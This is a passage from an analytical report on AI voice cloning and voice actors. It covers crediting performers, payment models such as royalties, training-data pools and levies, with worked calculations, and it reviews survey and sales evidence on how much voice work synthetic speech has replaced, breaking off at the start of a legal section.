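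The first two reasons apply less to voice actors, because some audiobook listeners follow particular narrators and most voice actors are freelancers who need to be known for their own work. The third applies more strongly, because a listener can hear the actor in a clone's speech, whereas few people could recognise one designer's influence on an image. An actor might be proud of an audiobook made with their cloned voice but horrified by a political advert, so performers should be able to choose whether to be credited for each use. As Kyi and colleagues note, French and German law already give authors a right to publish anonymously as well as a right to attribution.

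### Whom a credit would help

A credit has traditionally helped performers find work because a client who liked a voice had to hire the performer. If an audiobook credits a narrator's clone, the next publisher can license the clone instead of hiring the narrator, and the credit then advertises the company that sells the clone. Strangers can also use the narrator's name to find audio to clone.

Whether a performer gains from being named depends on the rest of the deal. Narrators on ACX earn money from each book their replica reads, so they still benefit from new interest in the clone. The actor behind the digital assistant earned nothing extra when the technology company rented out the voice, so naming that actor in every advert would mostly have helped the company find more customers.

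A list of training recordings would bring narrators even less work, since no client is likely to hire someone after finding their name among 20,000 others. The list would mainly be useful as evidence, because narrators could check whether a developer had used their audiobooks and then object or ask for payment. The developer could offer a private search for this, so that people who don't want their names connected with the model aren't publicly listed.

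### What would settle the matter

A sensible disclosure rule would require the company that makes a clone to record whose voice it is, what the performer has agreed to and which version of the clone produced each file. Anyone publishing the speech would have to say that it came from a clone, but would name the performer only if the performer wanted to be named. Juvela cites the European Union's AI Act as the most prominent law pushing companies to watermark synthetic speech. Marking speech as artificial helps listeners, but it doesn't connect the speech to the performer unless the mark also links to such a record.

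An auditor could check the rule by buying clips from several companies, passing them through common codecs and asking each company to name the performer. The auditor would have supplied some of the voices beforehand, with the performers' consent, and so would know the right answers. If companies could reliably name the right person, performers could be credited for clones without voice matching.

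Voice matching would need a stricter test before anyone used it to assign credit automatically. If performers and companies agreed to tolerate one wrong match per thousand clones of outsiders, an auditor would have to test about 3,000 such clones without a wrong match to be 95% confident that the software met this standard. Based on Kato's results, the best current model would make a wrong match within the first few dozen.

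To test whether outsiders can tell whose recordings trained a model, a developer could recruit 200 willing narrators and train its next general model on the recordings of 100 of them, chosen at random. Outside researchers would then try to identify those 100. If they did little better than chance, performers would have to rely on developers' records and audits of those records.

An audiobook shop could test whether credit brings performers work. With the narrators' agreement, it would name the narrator behind each clone on a random half of its cloned audiobooks, then count requests for new recordings by the narrators and for their clones. If naming narrators increased requests for their clones but not for new recordings, credit would benefit only narrators who are paid each time their clone is used.

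## Whether payment can keep pace with a model's use

A narrator earns more from a popular clone only if the contract ties payment to use. Performers and companies have tried or proposed five ways to pay for voices in AI. They differ in what has to be counted and in who loses money when customers use a voice more or less than expected.

| | What somebody must measure | Who bears the risk | If a company trains a new model from the old one or on its output |
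|---|---|---|---|
| **One-time licence** | Nothing after signing | The performer if use grows, the buyer if it doesn't | The performer earns nothing more |
| **Fee per session or project** | Hours recorded, or projects and periods of use | The client for each project, the performer if projects stop coming | The performer earns a new fee only if the contract covers the new model |
| **Royalty on each use of a clone** | The amount of speech customers generate | Mostly the performer | Royalties stop when customers move to a model outside the agreement |
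| **Pool for people in training data** | The model's revenue and each person's share of the recordings | All the contributors together | Contributors keep earning only if the pool also takes a share of the new model's revenue |
| **Levy on AI companies** | Revenue from synthetic speech, or the number of synthetic performers | The companies, and recipients if revenue falls | The levy still applies, whatever the new model learned from |

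### A session fee against a royalty

At the Ethovox rates on NAVA's page, a four-hour session pays $563 + (6 × $148) = $1,451, plus about $272 in benefit contributions. Ethovox owes the money within 30 days, even if no customer pays for the resulting voice.

ElevenLabs runs a marketplace called the Voice Library, where customers generate speech with other people's clones. In 2025, ElevenLabs gave its default royalty as about $0.03 per 1,000 characters of text. It estimated that a ten-minute script has about 9,000 characters, which would earn the performer $0.27. An hour of speech therefore earns about $1.62, and the royalty overtakes the session fee after

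$1,451 ÷ $1.62 ≈ 896 hours

of speech, or about 90 ten-hour audiobooks. If the $272 in benefits counts as pay, the figure rises to about 1,060 hours. ElevenLabs also equates 1,000 characters with 90 seconds of audio, a slower reading speed that would put the first figure at about 1,200 hours.

Performers would earn very different amounts under other published rates. ElevenLabs' *How much do voice actors make?* puts the lowest default rate at about 1.1 cents per 1,000 characters and says sought-after voices can earn up to 20 cents. ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum*, dated March 2026, caps the royalty at one cent a minute when a customer uses a clone in a live conversational agent. Kits AI, a rival marketplace, pays $0.20 for each minute of audio that users download, according to its *Monitoring your earnings*.

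| Royalty | Earnings per hour of speech | Hours needed to earn $1,451 |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, lowest default rate | $0.59 | 2,443 |
| ElevenLabs, live agents | $0.60 | 2,418 |
| ElevenLabs, usual default rate | $1.62 | 896 |
| ElevenLabs, highest rate | $10.80 | 134 |
| Kits AI | $12.00 | 121 |

ElevenLabs pays performers nothing for speech that customers generate on its free plan. To make a clone of the required quality, a performer needs at least half an hour of recordings and a $22 monthly subscription, which they can cancel afterwards. At the usual rate, paying customers must generate almost 14 hours of speech before the performer recovers the $22.

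The gap is even wider for audiobooks. At the usual rate, a narrator receives about $16 when their clone reads a ten-hour book, while a narrator who charges $200 per finished hour earns $2,000 for reading it. The clone would have to read more than 120 such books to match that fee. Some of those books would never have had a human narrator, so the narrator has not lost $2,000 on each. But a royalty this low replaces a narrator's income only if the clone reads far more books than the narrator could.

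Payment does keep pace with use for a few clones. *A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice* (Royle, 2026) profiles Victoria Lynn Carroll, an actor who spent about a day recording for each of two clones and earns more than $4,500 a month from them. Two eight-hour days at Ethovox's rates would have paid $5,270, which the clones earn within six weeks. Carroll says this income has made up for the voice work she has lost in recent years. To earn $4,500 a month at ElevenLabs' usual rate, a performer would need customers to generate about 2,800 hours of speech in that time.

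### How marketplace earnings are spread

The only figures on marketplace payouts come from the companies. ElevenLabs began paying for shared voices in February 2024, and its total payouts passed $1 million later that year, according to its *We crossed $1M in Voice Library Payouts*. By November 2025 the total was $11 million. Six months later it had doubled to more than $22 million, and over 10,400 people were earning money (ElevenLabs, 2026).

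If all 10,400 had been earning throughout those six months, the average would be about $176 each per month. At that rate, a performer would need a little over eight months to earn $1,451. A typical performer probably earns much less than the average, because a few people earn so much. In March 2024, the marketplace's top voice actor made about $4,000 a month. Novyny.live's *Some AI voice "donors" receive up to USD 10,000 per month* gives a higher figure for top earners, based on ElevenLabs' own blog.

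A hypothetical example shows how much the top earners could matter. If 200 people made $4,500 a month, they would take $5.4 million of the $11 million. The other 10,200 would average about $92 a month, and many of them would earn much less.

The company's announcement gives no median but profiles three successful people. One of them, Jessica Anne Bogart, an actor in animated series, has earned more from the marketplace than from her previous five years of acting. Bogart uses her real name there, and some customers who found her clone have hired her for live recording sessions, which is limited evidence that crediting a clone can bring its performer work. Another, Simon Patrick, makes a full-time living from his clone, but he had a long head start as the 202nd user to join the company's online forum.

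Many of the people earning money are not voice actors. Patrick's daughter, a novelist, earned enough from her clone to leave her day job, and a radio host in Idaho has put 20 voices on the marketplace. Every new voice gives customers another alternative to a professional's clone, so total payouts can grow quickly while the typical actor's royalties shrink.

### Who sets the rate

A royalty rises with use only as long as the rate holds steady. Under the 2026 addendum, ElevenLabs determines what goes into the rate, including how much each customer pays and how much speech they generate. It may show performers an estimate but does not guarantee it, and it can suspend anyone's payments at its discretion. ElevenLabs used to let performers choose between a default and a custom rate. The 2026 addendum describes only the default, though the company still says that performers choose a price tier.

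Performers can raise their rate by accepting a longer notice period, which is how long existing customers may keep using a clone after its owner withdraws it. ElevenLabs' *Payouts* says this can range from immediate removal to two years. A performer can lengthen the period later but never shorten it. Performers who most need money therefore have a reason to give up the most control, as they do when a client offers a higher fee for perpetual rights.

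The addendum also requires performers to give up any other royalties and "equitable remuneration", a payment that some countries' laws guarantee to performers on top of what their contract provides. Performers can follow their clone's use and earnings on a dashboard, but the addendum gives them no right to inspect the company's accounts. Ethovox's agreement with SAG-AFTRA includes that right and lets the union demand financial guarantees if it doubts that Ethovox will pay.

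Falling prices also threaten performers' royalties. In mid-2026, ElevenLabs charged $0.08 per 1,000 characters for its higher-quality speech and $0.04 for a faster model. A royalty of $0.03 for the same amount of text would take more than a third of the higher price and three-quarters of the lower one. If competition pushed the price down to $0.02, no company could keep paying that royalty for long. A company could keep paying a percentage royalty after the price cut, but performers' voices would have to be used much more for them to earn the same amount.

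### Paying by the project

Fees per project avoid this problem because they depend on the value of a performer's work, so they don't fall when generating speech becomes cheaper. DLA Piper (2025) explains that in American commercials, an advertiser pays for a replica's performance as if the actor had given it in person. That includes use fees for running the advert and holding fees for retaining the right to it between runs.

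Fees per project still require someone to count the adverts and the weeks they run, but this is much easier than counting every generated sentence. The union can check adverts by listening to them, though it would be harder to check a training video that never leaves a company's internal website. Fees per project also make little sense for a voice assistant, which is one project with no natural end.

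Narrativ, a platform for audio adverts, combined fees per project with strict limits on how a performer's clone could be used. SAG-AFTRA's *Addendum to the 2022 Audio Commercials Contract* (2024) allowed Narrativ to use a clone and its source recordings only for audio adverts sold through its platform, which ruled out training another product on them. If the performer ended the licence, Narrativ had to delete the clone and the recordings. When an advertiser had no union contract, Narrativ signed one as the employer, so the performer still got union rates. The addendum was due to expire in March 2025, when the two sides were to discuss renewing it.

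### What a share of a training pool is worth

None of these payments reaches the people whose recordings trained a general model unless they also have clones. Ethovox's agreement with SAG-AFTRA sets a minimum fee for training data, but the minimum depends on whether the recordings are new. Ten hours of new recording would cost at least $3,227. For existing recordings, the minimum is a single one-hour fee of $563, so Ethovox could license a ten-hour audiobook for about $56 an hour. The lower rate is reasonable in that the narrator does no new work, but the audiobook may be just as useful to the model. The narrator's share of later revenue is supposed to make up the difference.

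That share works like this:

Payment to performer i = s × R × hᵢ / H

Here s is the share of revenue that goes to performers (at least 3.6% in Ethovox's case), R is the revenue from the model, hᵢ is the number of hours the performer contributed, and H is the total hours from all performers. Suppose 100 actors contribute equally and the model brings in $1 million a year. At 3.6%, they would share $36,000, or $360 each. Revenue would have to reach about $4 million for each actor to earn another $1,451.

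Large models dilute the payments much further. If 50,000 speakers equally share a pool of $10 million a year, each gets $200. If the developer adds another 50,000 speakers and revenue stays the same, each gets $100. At Ethovox's percentage, a company would need about $278 million in annual revenue from the model to fund the pool.

Sharing the same money by hours recorded helps prolific narrators slightly. Qwen3-TTS was trained on 5 million hours of recordings. At $10 million a year, that comes to $2 an hour, so a narrator would earn $20 a year for a ten-hour book and $2,000 for a hundred of them. Hours are easy to check, but a slow reader would earn more than a fast one for the same words. Paying for each recording's effect on the model would be fairer, but nobody can yet measure that effect reliably.

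Finding the speakers and sending them their payments also costs money. If that cost $50 per person each year, it would use up a quarter of the $10 million. The company could save most of this by paying once every five years. It could also do so by giving the money to performers' health and pension funds, but contributors who don't belong to those funds would get nothing.

A pool is therefore a poor way to replace anyone's income. It makes more sense as recognition that the recordings have value, and as a reason for the developer to keep honest records. Paying 3.6% of revenue into the pool would hardly discourage the developer from training.

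### Levies and data dividends

A levy removes the need to trace anyone's recordings. The government or a union charges companies for producing or using synthetic speech, then decides who gets the money. The money could go to performers who have lost work, including the 99 actors in the earlier example who never licensed their voices.

American advertisers already owe a small fee of this kind when they use a synthetic performer alongside a human on camera. Under the terms in the Joint Policy Committee's *Client Alert 2025 JPC SAG AFTRA Commercials Contracts* (2025), they must pay it within 30 days of the first broadcast. The "Tilly tax" that film studios rejected would have gone into a compensation fund, according to TheWrap. Both charges depend on counting synthetic performers, which is easy in an advert or a film, but an online service that generates millions of short clips has no comparable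 unit to count.

A levy on revenue would suit such a service better. If AI companies earned $500 million a year from synthetic speech, a 2% levy would raise $10 million, or $2,000 each for 5,000 voice actors. A data dividend, a regular payment to everyone on the grounds that everyone's data helps to build AI, would divide the same $10 million among 50 million adults, who would get 20 cents each. In this example, the size of each payment depends far more on who receives the money than on the choice between a levy and a pool.

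The tax authority would have to decide what counts as revenue from speech. That is simple for a company that sells only voice generation. But if a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month and includes a voice, the company can argue that customers are paying for the text. A charge on each hour of generated speech would avoid that argument, though the rate would be the same for a cheap automated phone call and an expensive advert.

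A levy could also end up replacing performers' consent, because companies that pay it may argue that they have bought the right to train on anyone's recordings. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that paying the levy gives a company no rights in a recording.

### When a new model learns from an old one

A customer could easily avoid royalties by using speech from a performer's licensed clone to train a copy on another system. ElevenLabs recommends two to three hours of recordings for a high-quality clone, and the performer would earn about $4.86 at the usual rate for three hours of generated speech. The customer could then use the copy to generate as much speech as they liked without paying the performer again. ElevenLabs checks that people are cloning their own voices by having them read a short text within a set time, but this protects performers only on its own service.

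A marketplace can forbid this kind of copying and look for customers who generate unusually long stretches of varied speech. The rule is hard to enforce, though, because audiobook publishers also generate speech like this.

A company can also try to avoid paying its own contributors by training a new model on speech generated by the old one. Under the union's Ethovox agreement, Ethovox must negotiate again before using the performers' recordings for anything else, such as training a different kind of model. But the agreement defines recordings as those "made by or of Performers". Speech from a general model is arguably neither, because no performer spoke it and no performer's voice is recognisable in it. If Ethovox trained a successor entirely on that speech, it could claim that the successor contained nobody's recordings. Performers could reply that training a successor is a "use" of the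 first model, and that the agreement gives them a share of all revenue from its use. Clearer wording in the agreement would help both sides avoid an expensive dispute over this.

Synthetic speech can also dilute payments from a pool. Suppose a developer adds 5 million hours of generated speech to 5 million hours of human recordings. If the formula counts every hour, H doubles and the human contributors' payments fall by half, although the generated speech came from a model trained on their recordings. The formula should therefore count only human recordings.

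A contract could extend payment to any model built from the performer's recordings, from the parameters of a model trained on them, or from speech that such a model generated. The developer would have to record where each model's training data came from. Payment can't continue forever, because after several generations of models, almost every speech model may derive partly from almost every earlier contributor's recordings. Ending payment ten years after a recording was first used in training would be arbitrary, but both sides would know what they had agreed to.

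### Certainty or a share of success

A single payment avoids all this accounting and gives performers money when they need it, at a rate nobody can cut later. They don't have to trust a company's dashboard, worry that the company will go bankrupt, or wait for earnings to reach the $10 that ElevenLabs usually requires before it pays out. The writer who told Kyi and colleagues that her work belonged to the client once the client had paid for it might be content with such a deal. Another writer complained that the publisher profits from and adapts the work it buys while "you're not getting any cut of the share".

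Both writers can be right. Suppose 100 performers each license a clone, and over the clones' lifetimes royalties would pay 95 of them $500 each and the other five $100,000 each, an average of $5,475. If the company instead paid each performer a single fee of $1,451, 95 would be better off, but the group would receive only about a quarter as much in total.

A performer might sensibly take the $1,451 before anyone knows which five voices will succeed. The company can bear that risk more easily than any one performer because it holds all 100 licences, and its few successes pay for the many voices that hardly anyone uses. This is an argument for having the company pay something up front, but a weak one for letting it keep nearly all of the gains.

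An advance deals with both problems. As with many book contracts, the performer would get $1,451 at the start and collect further royalties only after earning back that amount. In the example, cutting the royalty rate by 18% would keep the company's total cost at $547,500, the same as with royalties alone. The 95 less popular performers would each keep $1,451, and the five successful ones would each earn about $82,000. Up-front payment is evidently possible, since ElevenLabs offers such fees to some professional actors whose voices it records in a studio.

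None of this helps if nobody can foresee how a voice will be used. An actor who recorded for a telephone menu in 2015 could not have set a fair price for a conversational agent in 2026, and neither could the client. The limits on products and time that protect consent would also help with payment, because both sides could negotiate a new price when they knew more.

### The figures that would decide it

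Marketplaces already hold most of the data needed to judge whether single payments are too low. Without naming anyone, they could publish how much paid and free speech each clone generated each year, the revenue from that speech and the payment to the performer. Even the median and the share going to the top 1% would show whether performers like Carroll are rare.

Companies that pay single fees would have to release the same figures on use and revenue, including revenue from later models trained on the recordings or on generated speech. An auditor could then work out what each performer would have earned from a typical royalty. If the fees roughly matched those royalties, performers gave up little in return for certainty. If the royalties would have been several times higher, and most of the difference came from products that did not exist at signing, one-time fees are too low for uses that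 nobody could foresee.

The comparison should include voices that failed and cover at least five years, since a clone that earns nothing in its first year may become valuable later. It should separate performers who could choose how to be paid from those who couldn't. Performers who expect their voices to be popular will tend to choose royalties, so their higher earnings would not show that royalties are better for everyone else.

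## How much voice work AI has replaced

A royalty does not help an actor whose clients have switched to someone else's synthetic voice, and nobody has yet counted how much work actors have lost this way. Sales figures suggest that AI had replaced very little paid audiobook work in the United States by the end of 2025. Yet in early 2026, about a fifth of the voice actors who answered an American survey knew of work they had lost to AI. The clearest reports of replacement are about cheap recordings such as e-learning and telephone messages, for which there are no comparable sales figures.

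### Freelance platforms

Online job posts would be the strongest evidence, since they don't depend on anyone's memory or guesses about AI. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), who work for Upwork and OpenAI, compared posts on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, with what people do in ChatGPT. The kinds of work that people often do in ChatGPT tended to make up a shrinking share of posts. For instance, content writing posts fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025.

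Upwork groups voice talent with acting and singing under "Performing Arts", and the researchers give no figure for voice alone. The category is not among the 15 largest gains or the 15 largest losses between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, so its share of posts fell by at most 0.09 percentage points or rose by at most 0.04. Even a change that small could matter, because the category may be tiny. If it made up 0.3% of posts, a fall of 0.09 points would be 30% of it. ChatGPT use is also a poor guide to voice work, because a client who wants synthetic narration can use a speech service instead.

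An earlier study, *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024), cannot measure the loss either. It examined about 1.39 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for writing, engineering and software work fell by 21% more than posts for data entry, video and audio services. The researchers treated the second group as less exposed to AI and used it as the baseline. Its audio services were mostly production and sound design, and any voice jobs lost there would have lowered the baseline and made the losses in writing look smaller. The data also ends six months after the cloning system VALL-E appeared. Brookings describes similar research on image and text generators, which also leaves out speech.

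### What voice actors report

Two trade surveys provide rougher evidence. NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2026) repeated a survey the association had run a year earlier. The British casting site Voiceovers surveyed its subscribers for *State of the Industry Report 2025*.

| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NAVA, February 5–21, 2025 | 1,305 volunteers | Nearly 15% had lost work to synthetic voices |
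| NAVA, January 22–February 22, 2026 | 1,379 volunteers | 21% had "knowingly lost work" to AI-generated voices |
| *State of the Industry Report 2025* | Subscribers, number not given | 65% earned less, 10% about the same and nearly 25% more, for any reason |

The 21% figure comes from NAVA's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (2026), a press release whose headline still gives the previous year's result. If everyone answered the question, the number of people reporting lost jobs rose from about 190 to about 290.

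NAVA's samples were not random, although chance would be an unlikely explanation for an increase of that size if they were. NAVA found its respondents through social media, Facebook groups for voice actors and its own contact list, and people who have lost work have more reason to reply. If all the 2026 responses came from the contact list of about 4,000 people, and nobody who ignored the survey had lost work, the true figure would be about 7%.

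The word "knowingly", by contrast, lowers the percentage, because actors can't report losing jobs they never heard about. The percentage also counts people rather than lost income, so an actor who lost one $200 recording counts the same as one who lost most of their income. If respondents counted losses from any earlier year, the percentage could rise every year even if AI were taking work at a steady rate.

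The British survey is more useful because it measures income, but it doesn't measure how much of the change was due to AI. A year earlier, nearly three-quarters of respondents had reported a fall in income and only 13% a rise. Responses were more positive in the later survey even though synthetic voices had also improved, which is hard to explain if AI was the only cause. However, actors who gave up the trade may have stopped subscribing, in which case the survey would miss their losses.

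In Australia, the Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance surveyed 394 performers, crew and other members. The results reported in AAP's *Actors, writers, voice artists call for urgent AI laws* cover respondents' fears and support for regulation, and give little indication of how much work they had lost.

### E-learning, telephone prompts and advertising

The Australian Association of Voice Actors told its government that generative AI had already taken many jobs in regional radio, internal corporate videos, e-learning and on-hold messages. The association is an interested party, but its claim is plausible. A client who needs a clear reading of a safety course has little reason to pay for a distinctive performance, and the audience can't choose another version. The association added that many of Australia's successful voice artists had learned their craft doing this work.

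AI may replace telephone prompts as well as the voices that read them. If a company replaces its recorded menu with an agent that talks to callers, there is no fixed script for an actor to read. Voices, a casting platform that also sells AI voices, reported in *AMPLIFIED 2026* that 29% of companies had introduced voice AI for customers. According to Voices' *The New Interface Era*, the research firm Censuswide surveyed 700 business leaders and consumers for that report. The survey measures adoption, but not how many of those companies had previously hired an actor.

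Falling prices have given advertisers a growing reason to switch to AI voices. In 2023, BusinessWorld's *Whose voice is it anyway?* compared a Colorado actor who charged $500 for a 60-second radio advert with an AI equivalent at $200 a minute. At ElevenLabs' mid-2026 price for its better speech, a one-minute script cost about 7 cents. That price excludes writing, editing and airtime, but the actor's fee now accounts for almost all of the price difference between a human recording and an AI one.

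In the radio test that Coats reported, listeners who weren't told which voices were synthetic gave advertisers little reason to pay for human ones. Rules that require advertisers to disclose synthetic voices could therefore protect more work than better performances by actors would. Advertising agencies may still prefer human voices. Voices (2025) announced that agencies agreed the human voice "still prevails", although the company earns money from both human and synthetic voices.

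### Audiobooks

Audiobooks have the best sales data. *U.S. Audiobook Sales Grew 9% in 2025, to $2.43 Billion* (Nawotka, 2026) reports that AI-narrated titles made up 0.03% of sales in the annual survey by the Audio Publishers Association, an American trade body. If that is a share of revenue, those titles brought in about $730,000.

In the earlier example, the narrator's fee for a ten-hour book was $2,000. At most 365 AI-narrated titles could have earned that much in 2025, so few publishers could have recovered such a fee from a year's sales of those books. This is good evidence that AI had taken little profitable narration by then. The evidence is weaker for self-published books and free recordings, which a publishers' survey may miss. It also covers only one year's sales, and a publisher may pay for a narrator in the hope of several years' sales.

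Counting titles would give a different impression. Publishers reported more than 750,000 active titles, roughly 225,000 (43%) more than a year earlier. If AI narrated 20,000 of these, they would have averaged about $36 each in sales, and hardly any of their authors could have afforded a narrator. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI narration*, puts the share of books with an audio edition at about one in 40, so AI could add many audiobooks without taking a job from anyone. Still, cheap AI-narrated titles can compete with human-narrated books for listeners' time.

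Producers use AI more widely than the sales figures suggest. *Who is Narrating the Future?* (Cox, 2026) describes a survey of 85 audio professionals for the Frankfurt Book Fair. Of these, 85% used AI somewhere in production and 15% used only people, but just 17% used AI in more than six stages. AI that removes background noise counts as use but doesn't replace a narrator. Respondents said they were using AI alongside people.

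In the same survey, the professionals reported savings of 20–50% in their second and third years, while technology companies had promised 85–95%. Forecasts therefore need to be treated separately from reported results. Half of the barriers to wider use came from limits set by literary agents, publishers and authors, so some of narrators' remaining work depends on contracts that they are not party to.

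Listeners' stated preferences are weak evidence of how much narration work AI has replaced. The Audio Publishers Association found that the share of listeners willing to try AI narration fell from 70% in 2025 to 61% in 2026, and only 16% said they had heard an AI-voiced title. In a NielsenIQ survey of 18,000 people in 11 markets, about half said they would try it. Dupuy (2026), in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*, points out that Audible commissioned that survey and hasn't detailed its methods. The two results are hard to compare, and people who say they would try an AI-narrated book may not buy one. Some listeners who said they had never heard an AI narrator may also have heard one without noticing.

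Audible says it will keep human performers and use savings from AI to produce more titles, but the effect on narrators' income is not yet known. On November 16, 2026, the company introduced short AI-voiced overviews of selected American audiobooks, according to Entangled Text's *Audible adds AI-voiced audiobook overviews* (2026). It builds them from reviews, synopses and other information about the books. Few narrators would have been hired to read such material, so the overviews seem to add new audio more than they replace narrators' work.

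### Games and dubbing

Games companies have used clones for work that actors would otherwise have done, but the known cases, such as Darth Vader in *Fortnite* and the actor cloned for pick-ups, involve particular characters or small revisions. Whiting (2025), an Australian researcher, says in *‘I can’t be friends with the machine’* that AI has badly affected voice actors in games, partly because many are contract workers whom studios can easily stop hiring. Neither the known cases nor the article shows how many recording sessions actors have lost.

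The figures for dubbing are no more reliable. 3DM's *AI正在抢走配音演员的饭碗！曝21%从业者已失业* (2026), an article on a Chinese games site, reports industry representatives' claims that the total number of orders is shrinking. Its headline says 21% were unemployed, but NAVA's figure was for those who had lost some work. The article also says that AI threatens the livelihoods of more than two million voice actors worldwide, which is a warning about the future rather than a count of losses.

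Audience complaints have sometimes led companies to withdraw AI voices. In December 2025, Amazon's Prime Video removed AI-generated English dubs of anime, including *Banana Fish*, after viewers and voice actors objected. The removal shows that the harm a poor synthetic performance does to a company's reputation can outweigh the savings in fees. It did not by itself give actors the work, because the company could offer subtitles instead.

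AI produced 95% of the 128,000 short dramas released in China in the first quarter of 2026. gen-ai.news' *AI-generated videos are already displacing actors and livestreamers across China's entertainment industry* (2026) takes this figure from the *Financial Times* and describes it as near-total displacement. But the figure is a share of output, and the remaining 5% is still 6,400 dramas in three months. We can't tell how many jobs disappeared without knowing how many dramas human casts made in earlier years. Many of the AI dramas may exist only because they cost so little to make.

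### Clones or generic voices

None of these surveys, sales figures or platform studies distinguishes between work lost to licensed clones, unlicensed clones and generic synthetic voices. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because a rule requiring consent to cloning would not apply to generic synthetic voices.

NAVA came closest by asking actors how they found out, and it lists three answers: a client told them that a synthetic voice was replacing them, a client's work stopped with little or no notice, or they heard a synthetic version of their own voice. The third suggests a clone but doesn't show whether the actor had licensed it. The other two fit all three causes. An actor whose work stopped may even have lost it to another person.

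Individual cases mostly involve unlicensed clones. The Chinese newspaper feature *AI“偷”走我的声音* ("AI 'stole' my voice"; Lai and Zhang, 2026) profiles Shen Anyu, a 31-year-old who narrated short videos. His rate had risen from two or three yuan per hundred characters to about ten. In November 2023, a friend sent him a video whose voice had his rhythm and pronunciation habits. More such videos followed, and his orders and income fell sharply. He belongs to an online group of more than 400 voice actors with similar problems. A company later offered him a single payment for the right to use his voice in AI, but he refused because he expected a licensed clone to replace his remaining work.

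The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Causes Economic Harm to Chinese Voice Actors* (2026) also records lost contracts, but its account is an AI-generated summary of a news article, so it adds little independent support. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Calls for law as AI rogues plunder Australian creatives* that an Australian Senate inquiry heard of an actor whose client cancelled his contract and copied his voice.

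Unlicensed clones are the easiest cases to discover, because actors recognise their own voices. An actor who loses a job to a generic voice, or to a licensed clone of someone else, won't hear their own voice in the recording and may never hear the recording at all. *From cloning romance authors to YouTube piracy, AI is transforming audiobooks* (Weber, 2026) discusses cloned voices of romance authors. If an author or their estate agrees to such a clone, the narrator who would have read the book loses work to a licensed voice. Case reports therefore probably exaggerate the share of losses caused by unlicensed clones.

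Generic or stock voices are probably the main cause of lost work in cheap corporate recordings. A client who only needs clear speech gains little by copying a particular actor's voice and takes on a legal risk. In the British survey, 61% of actors who called their accents neutral had a negative view of the industry's health, compared with 50% of those with regional or other accents. This is weak evidence for the same explanation, since generic voices supply neutral speech most readily. But the question was about the state of the trade, so the difference can't show who lost jobs or why.

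### Budgets, strikes and newcomers

Voice actors could have lost income even without AI. Fox (2026), in *NAVA President Tim Friedlander on the Future of Voice Acting*, describes how online casting, home studios and remote work had already made an actor's location less important. This lets more people compete for each job. If 25 newcomers joined the hundred actors in the earlier example and clients still offered 1,000 jobs, the average would fall from ten jobs to eight. Every established actor could truthfully report losing a fifth of their work, even though no client had used a synthetic voice. Some respondents to the British survey blamed an oversaturated market.

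Film and television budgets have also shrunk. Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, reports that American creative and media employment has fallen by 200,000 since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. But in a discussion, SAG-AFTRA's chief economist and its chief negotiator said that studios' spending on television series reached an unsustainable level that same year, and they pointed to a slow recovery after the actors' strike. The fall in employment therefore began from a peak, and it covers many jobs besides voice work.

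The video game strike is a poor explanation for the rise in NAVA's figure between 2025 and 2026. The first survey took place during the strike and the second after it ended, so if some actors blamed AI for work the strike had stopped, that would have inflated the 2025 figure. The strike also explains little about e-learning or telephone messages, because union contracts don't cover most of that work.

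AI has also created some voice work besides the live sessions that a few marketplace clones have led to. 404 Media's *Voiceover Artists Weigh the 'Faustian Bargain' of Lending Their Talents to AI* describes actors' job boards flooded with offers to record voices for AI. These jobs can pay well, but the recordings may help build AI voices that later compete with the actors for work.

Rising demand for video may create more lasting work. Chin and colleagues found that video and animation's share of Upwork posts rose by 1.38 percentage points between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, to almost 10%. More videos could mean more narration, but the posts don't show how many clients want a human voice. Nobody has compared the number of new jobs with the number lost.

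### Data that could separate the causes

Upwork could start by publishing the number of voice jobs each month, with their fees, languages and types of recording. Absolute numbers matter because voice work could lose jobs while keeping its share of a shrinking market. Other casting sites could publish the same data, including for posts where the client hired nobody.

The gradual spread of synthetic speech across languages offers a way to estimate AI's effect. Researchers could compare languages that gained good synthetic voices in a given year with languages that still lacked them:

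Effect = (change in voice jobs where AI voices arrived) − (change where they did not)

If voice jobs fell by 30% in the first group and 10% in the second, the estimated effect would be a loss of 20 percentage points. Weak budgets and an influx of newcomers should affect both groups, so the subtraction removes much of their influence. Demirci and colleagues used the same general method to compare kinds of work. The estimate is reliable only if jobs in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which they might not have, because companies tend to add the languages with the fastest-growing markets.

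The rival explanations for why actors are getting less work also predict different patterns. If budgets are shrinking, clients should produce less audio of every kind. If newcomers are entering the field, the number of human recordings should hold steady while each actor gets fewer. If AI is replacing actors, clients should publish as much audio as before, or more, from fewer human sessions. Audiobook shops could test this by noting whether a person, a clone or a generic AI voice read each title.

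To find out which kinds of synthetic voice replaced performers, researchers would need speech companies to cooperate. A company's records show whether a customer uploaded a voice sample, chose a marketplace clone or described a voice in words. Checking the samples against signed permissions would separate licensed from unlicensed clones. Researchers could then ask randomly selected customers what they had used for similar recordings two years earlier, and request the old invoices. An invoice showing that a customer had paid an actor for the same series of training videos would be much better evidence of replacement than a customer's statement that they might have hired one.

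Researchers should track a group of voice actors' invoices over several years and keep following those who leave the trade. Actors who move into other work have probably lost the most, and surveys of people still in the trade exclude them.

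## What the courts and statutes protect

An actor who loses work to a synthetic voice can sue only if someone has used something the law lets the actor control, not merely because a client chose a cheaper voice. Copyright covers recordings, and the right of publicity covers commercial use of a person's identity. Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, and contract law enforces what the client promised.

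Copyright protects a fixed work, such as the audio file of a narrator reading one chapter, but not the voice the narrator uses in every job. Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act also allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an existing one. Congress wrote this rule long before AI voice cloning, but it applies equally to a system that generates new sentences in a narrator's voice.

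The narrator may not own the recording either. The IAPP explains that American law does not count the sound accompanying a film, television programme or video game as a sound recording. If the contract calls such a job "work made for hire", the client counts as its author and the actor has no copyright claim.

### How Lovo obtained two actors' voices

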